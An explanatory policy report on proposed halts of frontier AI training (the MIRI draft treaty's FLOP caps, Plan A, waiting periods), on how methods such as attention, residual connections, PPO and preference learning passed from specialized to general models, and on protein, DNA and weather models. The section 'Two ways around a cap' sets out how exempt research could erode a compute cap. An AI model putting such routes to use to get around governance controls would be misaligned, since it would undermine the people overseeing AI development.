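# Specialized AI Progress During a Halt on General-Purpose Training

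## What would a training halt stop, and what would it leave running?

A training halt is an agreement or law that, for some period, stops or caps the training of the most capable ("frontier") general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. Specialized models learn one field or one kind of data, such as protein sequences, weather records or the control of a robot arm. Supporters of a halt mostly fear that further training of general-purpose models will lead to superintelligence, AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. Few of them want to stop specialized work such as weather forecasting. Most proposals therefore leave a good deal of AI training and research lawful (the "exempt work"), either on purpose or because the rule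 happens not to cover it.

How large the remainder is depends on what the rule measures, and the usual candidate is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model is a network of simple arithmetic steps that use a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run sets those numbers. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more batches for weeks or months.

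Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In this stage, a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Predicting text of every kind takes some grasp of grammar, facts and argument, which gives these models their breadth. Post-training is everything after that. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of copying examples. A program or a judge scores each attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

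Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Going backward through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, which adds another 4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, is a decent test of this estimate. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any given token, and it was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times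 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the published estimates of about 3 × 10^24.

The formula works equally well for a transformer whose tokens stand for amino acids instead of words. It works less well for RL, because generating the model's many attempts adds arithmetic that the formula doesn't include.

### A draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP

The most useful reference point is the full treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body runs the agreement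 day to day. The draft uses two thresholds to divide all new training into three bands. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rule of thumb and the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common data-center AI chip.

| Size of run | Rule in the MIRI draft | What fits, by the rule of thumb | Time on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about 1.7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens | Up to about a week |
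| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Up to about 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-V3 and anything larger | More than two years |

Training runs in the middle band would need approval as well as monitoring. A developer would have to report the training code, the data and a FLOP estimate beforehand. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the partly trained model showed worrying abilities. To make the compute limits enforceable, states would also move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Anyone training outside those facilities would then need years to reach the cap.

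Existing models could go on serving users. A tighter limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of models that predate the agreement.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, and a rule meant to prevent a dangerous model has to apply before the model exists. Their draft instead counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can check because large runs need thousands of expensive chips. It counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or as the raw total, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce the figure by using lower-precision numbers. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even where no statute sets a threshold.

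The level of the cap is a guess, as the drafters acknowledge. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and the largest known runs that year used roughly 500 times as much. Those runs caused no catastrophe, so a critic can fairly ask why the cap is so low. The drafters answer that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms produce more capable models from the same FLOP every year, so a cap needs a safety margin.

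The most important feature of the cap for specialized AI is that it applies to training runs regardless of their purpose. The draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the world. Its drafters concede that this may be too broad and might cover spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because a ban on language models alone would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by another route. A protein model that needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore as illegal as a chatbot of that size, unless the technical body grants one of the carve-outs the draft allows for things like medical technology. Specialized models escape the halt mostly by being small, since a 10^21 FLOP run is legal whatever it trains.

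One of the draft's assumptions has become less secure since November 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that a halt on training works only if it comes before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run or that can substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would also need to control how models are used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the fall of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited much of that to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is well short of full automation, but it means that a halt today would leave existing models available as research assistants for whatever work stayed legal.

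### Proposals that limit something else

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a world that adopts the plan and delays superintelligence to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) outlines the plan. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and put them in data centers that each side can audit. Companies then keep training general-purpose models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human minds and use those systems to work out how to make smarter systems safe.

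Under Plan A, training of general models continues at a limited speed for most of the plan, with a long halt near the end. Its supporters think going too slowly is also dangerous, because treaties weaken over time (New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, expired in 2026), the hidden 1.5% of chips keeps running, and better hardware eventually puts dangerous training within reach of a university. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about how firmly the plan holds back algorithm research. One critic argued that it would not stop someone from finding a far more efficient learning algorithm, and wanted penalties for sharing new findings. Another commenter called that overstated and pointed to passages in which the plan deliberately slows algorithmic progress. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules but worried that restricting what researchers may say would make it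 harder for the public to judge AI risks.

Other proposals target the research that leads up to large runs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out rules for American companies alone. The strictest is a temporary pause in which a company must spend all its computing power serving outside customers. A looser version reserves at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. These rules affect specialized work differently than the MIRI draft does. Because they apply to frontier companies, a biotechnology firm training a protein model would be unaffected, while a frontier company with its own protein team would, on a strict reading, have to stop that team's training during the full pause.

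Waiting periods restrict the use of a new model, not its training. The same August proposals would let companies use a model in their AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposes a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve later frontier models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though he calls the uncertainty high.

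Under the mildest proposal, from the Washington think tank IFP, the government would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Policy would shift computing power and talent elsewhere only if companies did that research, partly into safety work and partly into new applications of AI. Many of those applications would presumably be specialized, so the policy would promote work that a halt would only allow to continue.

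### Where things stood in December 2026

No halt is in force anywhere, but the political mood has shifted. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that calls for new restrictions were building in Washington as the balance of power there was about to shift.

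The closest thing to a halt so far is a short, voluntary and partial delay at Anthropic. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (its parameters). Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff onto such work, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It did not pause its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

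StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, shared the passage announcing the pause on the forum LessWrong. One commenter asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the gap on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle, but outsiders can't yet settle the question.

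If the six-week delay is exactly what Amodei says, Lifland estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that figure is a little low. The 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most office work by about four. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they depend on its assumptions, chiefly about how much AI research speeds up further AI research. Still, the gap between them is a warning for any halt that stops big runs but lets research continue. The comparison is limited, because Anthropic can put everything it learned into a full-size run after six weeks, while nobody could lawfully do so under a cap that lasts for years.

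Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, ABC News reported. But he opposes a general halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He wants legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a government power to block models whose abilities have outpaced their safety measures.

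Lifland assumes the same short lead but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than a lead of months allows, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate for either Plan A or something like the MIRI draft. He would resume research only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Scher and colleagues likewise think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

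The main question is how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two of careful engineering is enough, Amodei's plan is reasonable and a halt would needlessly give up a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest of his case more than he argues for it. That seems fair for the opening of Amodei's essay. But nobody on the other side has shown that making very capable AI safe takes decades.

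The longer a halt lasts, the more exempt work would accumulate. The halt in the MIRI draft might last for decades. Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming. Under either proposal, researchers would spend years on whatever work the rules still permitted.

### Two ways around a cap

Exempt work could weaken a halt without anyone breaking the rules. For example, a team working on proteins, robots or mathematical proofs might invent a network design, a training algorithm or a way of producing data that also makes language models better. A general-purpose model could then become more capable within the same 10^24 FLOP, and would start from a higher level of ability when the halt ended. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has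 fallen about threefold a year, and their draft restricts AI research partly for that reason. How much of that progress could come from specialized fields depends on how well their methods carry over to general-purpose models.

The other way is through the specialized systems themselves, which might become generally capable at a size the cap allows or under an exemption written for a field such as medicine or self-driving cars. A model trained on video, simulated worlds or formal proofs is specialized because of its training data, but that doesn't guarantee that its abilities will stay in one field. Language models developed broad abilities by learning to predict text.

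## Which methods have passed from specialized systems into general models?

Today's language models largely use methods that researchers first developed for narrower problems. The design of their layers comes from work on image recognition and machine translation, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant comes from work on Atari games and simulated robots. If a halt ten years ago had stopped only general-purpose training, most of that research would probably have gone ahead.

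Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has estimated the training compute of many of the original systems. Those estimates matter because the MIRI draft would require neither approval nor monitoring for training below 10^22 FLOP.

### Image recognition, translation and the Transformer

By 2015, image-recognition teams had found that adding layers to a network past a certain depth made it worse instead of more capable. A 56-layer network made more mistakes than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. In principle, the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged and done no harm, but training didn't find that solution.

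He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, gave the input a way around. Where an ordinary block of layers turns its input x into F(x) and passes that on, a residual block passes on

output = x + F(x)

The block then only has to learn a correction to its input. If no correction helps, F(x) shrinks toward zero and x passes through nearly unchanged. With this change, the Microsoft team trained networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as the earlier VGG networks. A combination of these networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an error rate of 3.57%.

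The equation for a residual connection is not specific to images. Google's Transformer, published in June 2017, has one around each of its layers, and GPT-1, OpenAI's first general language model, inherited them a year later. These connections helped general models become deeper, since a network with dozens of layers is very hard to train without some such bypass.

Attention, the Transformer's other main ingredient, began as a repair to translation software. In 2014 a typical neural translator read a sentence word by word and squeezed it into one list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the translation. Long sentences suffered. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the second network look back at every word of the original and weigh which ones mattered for the next word. In the modern version, each token has three vectors: a query (what it is looking for), a key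 (what it offers to others) and a value (its content). The network then calculates

weight of token j for token i = softmax of (query_i · key_j) / √d

new vector for token i = sum over j of weight × value_j

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

For three years, attention was an add-on to recurrent networks, which process words one at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses attention without the recurrent network. It processes all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. The Transformer set a single-model record on English-to-French translation after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs. OpenAI later calculated that a Transformer could beat a leading 2014 translation model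 with 61 times less training compute.

The Transformer was built for translation, but it also did well at working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. General use followed quickly, perhaps because translation, though a narrow task, uses ordinary text as data and so is close to general language modeling. Training GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 2018. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 in 2020, some 17,000 times as much, and a recurrent network would have used the chips far less efficiently.

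### Atari games and simulated robots

Because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, one bad update can do lasting damage. The model gets worse, then collects worse data, then learns from that. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by limiting how much each update can change the model's behavior. For every action the model took, their algorithm (PPO) calculates a ratio r, the action's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before. It also estimates an advantage A, how much better the action turned out than expected. It then maximizes the average of

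min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r inside a narrow band. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a successful action had a 10% chance. Raising that chance to 12% earns full credit, and raising it further earns nothing. The software can then reuse each batch of attempts for several updates without straying far from the behavior that produced them.

The team tested PPO on simulated robot locomotion and Atari games. OpenAI soon made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm because it was easy to use and worked well, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

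Atari games come with a score, but most things people want from a machine don't. In the same summer, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to do without one. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It assigns each clip a total reward, R0 or R1, and the formula

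P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R1 / (e^R0 + e^R1)

turns the two totals into a probability. If clip 1's total is higher by 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices, and the agent then does ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward model as its score. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's activity, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach complicated new behaviors.

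According to *B-Pref* (2021), the original experiments used TRPO and A2C rather than PPO. OpenAI combined the two 2017 inventions in 2019, when it fine-tuned GPT-2 on people's choices between pieces of text, and then at full scale in InstructGPT, released in January 2022. Language models had the same problem as the robots. Nobody can write a program that scores how helpful an answer is, but a person can say which of two answers is better.

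Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much the same method. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's count, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. If general-purpose training had halted right after GPT-3, the method that produced ChatGPT would still have fit under the MIRI draft's limit for existing models, which at 10^23 FLOP is about twenty times higher.

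Learning from pairwise comparisons has lasted better than PPO itself. Some developers now train on preferences without reinforcement learning, and others use simpler relatives of PPO such as GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics.

### Go and poker

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible future moves. It learned from human games which moves were plausible, then improved by playing against itself. During a match it searched only the promising lines and chose the move most likely to win. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned without human games. Its network proposes moves, the search finds better ones, and training teaches the network to propose those better moves unaided, so each round of search starts from a stronger network.

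Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that an approach inspired by AlphaGo lay behind Gemini's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He doesn't say which techniques, and he was writing for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary. An outside commentator quoted by ITPro was more modest, calling AlphaGo an important precursor but a generation removed from large language models.

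The best evidence against a literal transfer comes from DeepSeek, which tried AlphaZero-style tree search while building R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and gave it up. Text offers far more possible continuations at each step than a board game does, and it was hard to train a network to judge a half-finished argument. DeepSeek instead trained R1 with plain reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1 and AlphaZero both learned from their own attempts, but that approach isn't specific to games.

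Poker research has influenced general models mostly through Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019), programs that beat professional players. He found that letting a poker program think for a few seconds improved its play as much as an enormous increase in training. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, where he worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model. It was released in September 2024 and answers better the longer it thinks. OpenAI never published how it trained o1, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses any poker algorithm, but the idea that more thinking time improves results clearly carried over.

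A cap on training compute doesn't limit the search a system does when it is used. Epoch AI estimates that Pluribus used 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP in training, about 8,000 times less than Libratus, and Pluribus did much of its computation while playing poker.

### Diffusion, from pictures to text

The newest transfer, of diffusion from image generators to language models, is still under way. An image diffusion model learns to predict the clean version of a picture from copies with varying amounts of random noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps. Words can't be made slightly noisy in the same way, so a text diffusion model masks tokens and learns to fill in the blanks. To write, it starts from a stretch of blanks, fills in the ones it is most confident about, and repeats. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) follows the same progression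 from noisy images to masked text.

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, while a diffusion model can fill in many at once. The startup Inception released Mercury, a commercial diffusion language model, in February 2025. Mercury 3 followed in October 2026 and is more than 40 times larger, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and runs four to eight times faster, at over 1,000 tokens a second.

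Google converted its existing model Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma with further training that used fewer than 10% as many tokens as Gemma's original training (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). The converted model works on blocks of 256 tokens and finalizes about 20 of them per pass through the network, which comes to roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single H100.

Speed is what the method has given so far. Trained from scratch, a diffusion language model needs more compute than an ordinary one to predict text equally well. The usual figure was 16 times as much. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 small models to check it. Part of the gap came from the scoring. Earlier studies had graded diffusion models on a pessimistic bound, averaged over random word orders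 that the models never use when they write. Exact scoring of the same trained models cut the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8. Models that write in blocks of 32 tokens, with a design that processes finished and unfinished text separately, got it down to 7.8, and blocks of 4 tokens to 3.0, though small blocks give up much of the speed. (Volodymyr Kuleshov, one of the senior authors, also co-founded Inception, so he has a stake in diffusion looking cheap.)

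Needing 3 to 8 times as much training compute is a handicap under a FLOP cap. If that multiple held at large scale, a diffusion model trained from scratch with 10^24 FLOP would match an ordinary model trained with between 1 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Converting an existing model avoids most of the extra compute. If a halt left existing models in service, a developer could run a faster model for longer on the same chips, which is more useful now that models gain so much from thinking time.

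### How small the original runs were

The FLOP figures are Epoch AI's, and each is for one training run, leaving out the failed experiments before it.

| Method | Built for | Original run (FLOP) | Early landmark in general language models | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Translation, 2014 | 1.6 × 10^18 | GPT-1, June 2018 | Almost 4 years |
| Residual connections | Image recognition, 2015 | 1.0 × 10^19 | GPT-1, June 2018 | 2.5 years |
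| Transformer | Translation, 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | GPT-1, June 2018 | 1 year |
| Preference learning | Atari, simulated robots, 2017 | No estimate | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4.5 years |
| PPO | Atari, simulated robots, 2017 | No estimate | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4.5 years |
| Search and self-play | Go, 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | o1, September 2024 (as an influence) | Over 8 years |
| Diffusion | Images, 2020 | 7.8 × 10^19 | Mercury, February 2025 | Almost 5 years |

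Every training run with an estimate used less than 10^22 FLOP. Training the original Transformer would take about eight minutes on 16 H100 chips at full speed. The estimates don't cover PPO or preference learning, but DQN, DeepMind's 2013 Atari player, took about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, and similar agents were still far below the limit in 2017.

Go is the one case where it is unclear whether training would have needed approval. Epoch AI says its compute estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence, and AlphaGo would exceed the approval threshold if its estimate were too low by a factor of 10. An earlier Epoch report, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), put AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP, over 150 times Epoch's newer figure of 6.5 × 10^20. DeepMind would have needed approval under the earlier estimate.

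For the other methods, a limit on the number of chips would slow researchers more than a limit on the size of each run. None of the models that Wang and colleagues trained exceeded 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so they could have trained each one without notifying an inspector. Training all of them took about 136,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200, which is roughly two and a half times as fast as the H100. On the largest private cluster the MIRI draft allows, the same study would take more than two years.

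### The traffic in the other direction

Specialized fields have borrowed at least as much as they have lent. ESM-1b, a protein model that Facebook AI Research published in 2020, treats a protein as a sentence whose letters are amino acids. It learns by guessing amino acids that have been hidden, the same method Google had used to train its language model BERT two years before. ProtBERT and ProtT5 are named after the language models they adapt. Weather forecasting took longer to borrow these methods. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from 2023, is a Transformer that works on blocks of atmosphere instead of words. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which forecasts weather with diffusion, appeared in May 2024, months before the first Mercury diffusion language model.

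Models that borrow a method often use far more compute than the work that introduced it. ProtBERT's largest version took 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP and Pangu-Weather took 4.0 × 10^22, each thousands of times as much as the original Transformer. ESM3, a 2024 protein model, took about 1.1 × 10^24, which would put it just over the MIRI cap. Under the draft's rules, inspectors would therefore examine the code of a weather model that applies a six-year-old idea but would not learn of an eight-minute run that contains a new one.

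Because these fields now share the same toolkit, a technique that makes a protein Transformer train faster may need little adaptation to work on text. A halt on general models would also cut specialized fields off from their main source of methods.

### Why the record may mislead

The examples above are all methods that transferred, and nobody keeps a list of those that didn't. Generative adversarial networks dominated image generation for years after 2014 but never caught on for text. Batch normalization, which helped train the 2015 residual networks, mostly lost out to a different technique in language models. In 2016 Google Brain used 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP to search for better network designs with software, about 300 times the compute used to train the Transformer, which people designed by hand. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft player, took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and contributed little that language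 models use. A fair test would list every promising method from, say, 2015 and count how many ended up in general models. Surely only a small fraction did, but one good method a decade could undermine a halt.

The methods that passed into general models came from image recognition, translation, games and simulated robots, and none began in biology or weather forecasting. In most of these cases, AI researchers chose the task because it was a convenient place to test general ideas. This suggests that exempt work by AI researchers on toy problems is more of a concern than a hospital's imaging model. However, biology and weather forecasting have had large models for only a few years, and the delays in the table run as long as eight years, so methods from these fields may not have had time to spread.

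The value of several methods became clear only when they were used in large general-purpose models. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 as a better translation model, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 later showed that the same kind of network could learn hundreds of tasks if trained on enough text. A halt would prevent such demonstrations only at the largest scales. Under the MIRI draft, GPT-2 (1.9 × 10^21 FLOP) would need no approval, and GPT-3 and InstructGPT would fall below the cap but need approval. Reasoning is the most likely exception, because R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, most of it to train the underlying general model.

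Finally, the methods spread through researchers who worked on both kinds of system, and through open publication. Alec Radford co-wrote the PPO paper and led GPT-1's development a year later. John Schulman, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who led the two 2017 papers on reinforcement learning, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Brown took the lesson from his poker work to OpenAI. Nearly all the original papers were free to read within weeks of the research.

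A halt would change how methods spread through both researchers and publications, and not necessarily for the better. Researchers whose general-purpose projects became illegal would look for jobs in robotics, biology and video, where they would know better than their colleagues which new methods would also work on text. They could still use existing models to help test them, so past delays in transferring methods may be a poor guide to future ones. Publication is easier to restrict, but a ban on every paper with a possible use in language models would have had to include the papers on He's image classifier in 2015 and Google's translation system in 2017, and it is hard to see who would have thought to include them at the time.

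## Could protein, genome and weather models grow into general ones?

ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a DNA model, each took about as much training compute as a capable language model, but that did not make them general. Neither can hold a conversation or write a computer program, mostly because of what they learned to predict.

### Filling gaps in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is a Transformer that takes in a protein's sequence of amino acids, its shape and its function. Shapes are continuous, so a separate network first has to convert them into tokens. One half of that network replaces the geometry around each amino acid with a code from a fixed list, and the other half turns the codes back into atomic coordinates,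 as *One protein is all you need* (2024) describes.

ESM3 learns as ESM-1b did, by guessing tokens that the software has hidden. The quantity it tries to reduce is

loss = − sum over hidden tokens of ln(probability given to the true token)

A blind guess among 20 amino acids gives the true one a probability of 5% and adds 3.0 to the loss, while a correct guess made with 90% confidence adds only 0.1. Because training hides different tokens each time, the finished model can fill almost any gap. It can predict a shape from a sequence, or propose a whole protein from a few keywords and a fragment.

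The team's best-known demonstration was a new fluorescent protein. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that it glows in the laboratory even though its sequence is only 58% identical to that of its closest known relative. The first design to glow was about 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins, but a second round of design that started from it reached normal brightness.

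*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) attributes ESM3's reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, but the figure far more plausibly belongs to the largest, with 98 billion. One pass over the 771 billion training tokens would take the smallest version about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach the reported total, while the largest would have needed between two and three. This matters for a halt because anybody can download the smallest version, and a single-pass run of that size would need no approval.

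### Autocomplete for DNA

The nonprofit Arc Institute and Nvidia released Evo 2 in February 2025. The model's tokens are the four letters of DNA, and it learns to predict each letter from the ones before it. A user can type the start of a gene and the model will continue it, which Stanford University (2025) compares to ChatGPT finishing a sentence.

Evo 2 can use up to a million letters of context. Ordinary attention would need a great deal of computation at that length because it compares every letter with every other. Evo 2's network, StripedHyena 2, therefore uses long convolutions in place of many attention layers, which lets it combine information from distant positions with less computation.

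The same predictions can flag harmful mutations without any extra training. The user runs the model on two versions of a stretch of DNA and calculates

score = ln P(sequence with the mutation) − ln P(original sequence)

A very negative score means the mutation breaks patterns that evolution has tended to preserve. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) scored mutations this way in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. A model built for the job can do much better. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of a gene behind a blood-vessel disorder, the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 ranked a harmful mutation above a harmless one about 71% of the time. AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model specialized in protein mutations, did so about 94% of the time. That comparison covered only 39 mutations, 11 of them harmless, and the larger version of Evo 2 might do better.

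Evo models can also write DNA. Scientists have used them to design complete genomes for a small, 11-gene virus that infects bacteria, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026).

Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and read about 9.3 trillion letters, slightly more than one pass through its dataset. By the rule of thumb,

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

which is more than twice the cap. The rule fits Transformers best, and Evo 2 is only partly one, but Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reaches a similar total by putting the run at about twice ESM3's compute. It also puts Evo 2 at about 150 times the compute of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that helped win a Nobel Prize. The most celebrated model in the field would thus have fitted easily under the cap.

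### Weather from the last six hours

Weather models predict physical quantities rather than letters in a sequence. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, divides the globe into about a million grid points and describes each with 227 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. It was trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather records to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the recorded weather. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, with each prediction fed back in as input for the next.

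GraphCast takes less than a minute to do this on a single chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from Europe's main forecasting center, on about 90% of the 1,380 quantities its developers compared. Microsoft's Aurora, from 2024, is a larger model trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. With fine-tuning, it also forecasts air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones.

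That is a real kind of breadth, and it takes little compute. GraphCast trained on 32 of Google's chips for about four weeks, using at most 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Aurora's pretraining ran on 32 Nvidia A100s for about two and a half weeks, using at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Chips never run at full speed for a whole run, so the true figures are lower and could fall below the approval threshold.

| Model | Learned from | Parameters | Training FLOP | Rule in the MIRI draft |
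| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Weather and climate data | 1.3 billion | At most 1.5 × 10^22 | Near the approval threshold |
| GraphCast | Weather records | 37 million | At most 2.1 × 10^22 | Near the approval threshold |
| Evo 2, small | DNA | 7 billion | About 1 × 10^23 | Approval |
| ESM3, largest | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Evo 2, large | DNA | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
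| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 671 billion (37 billion in use per token) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

### What breadth would take

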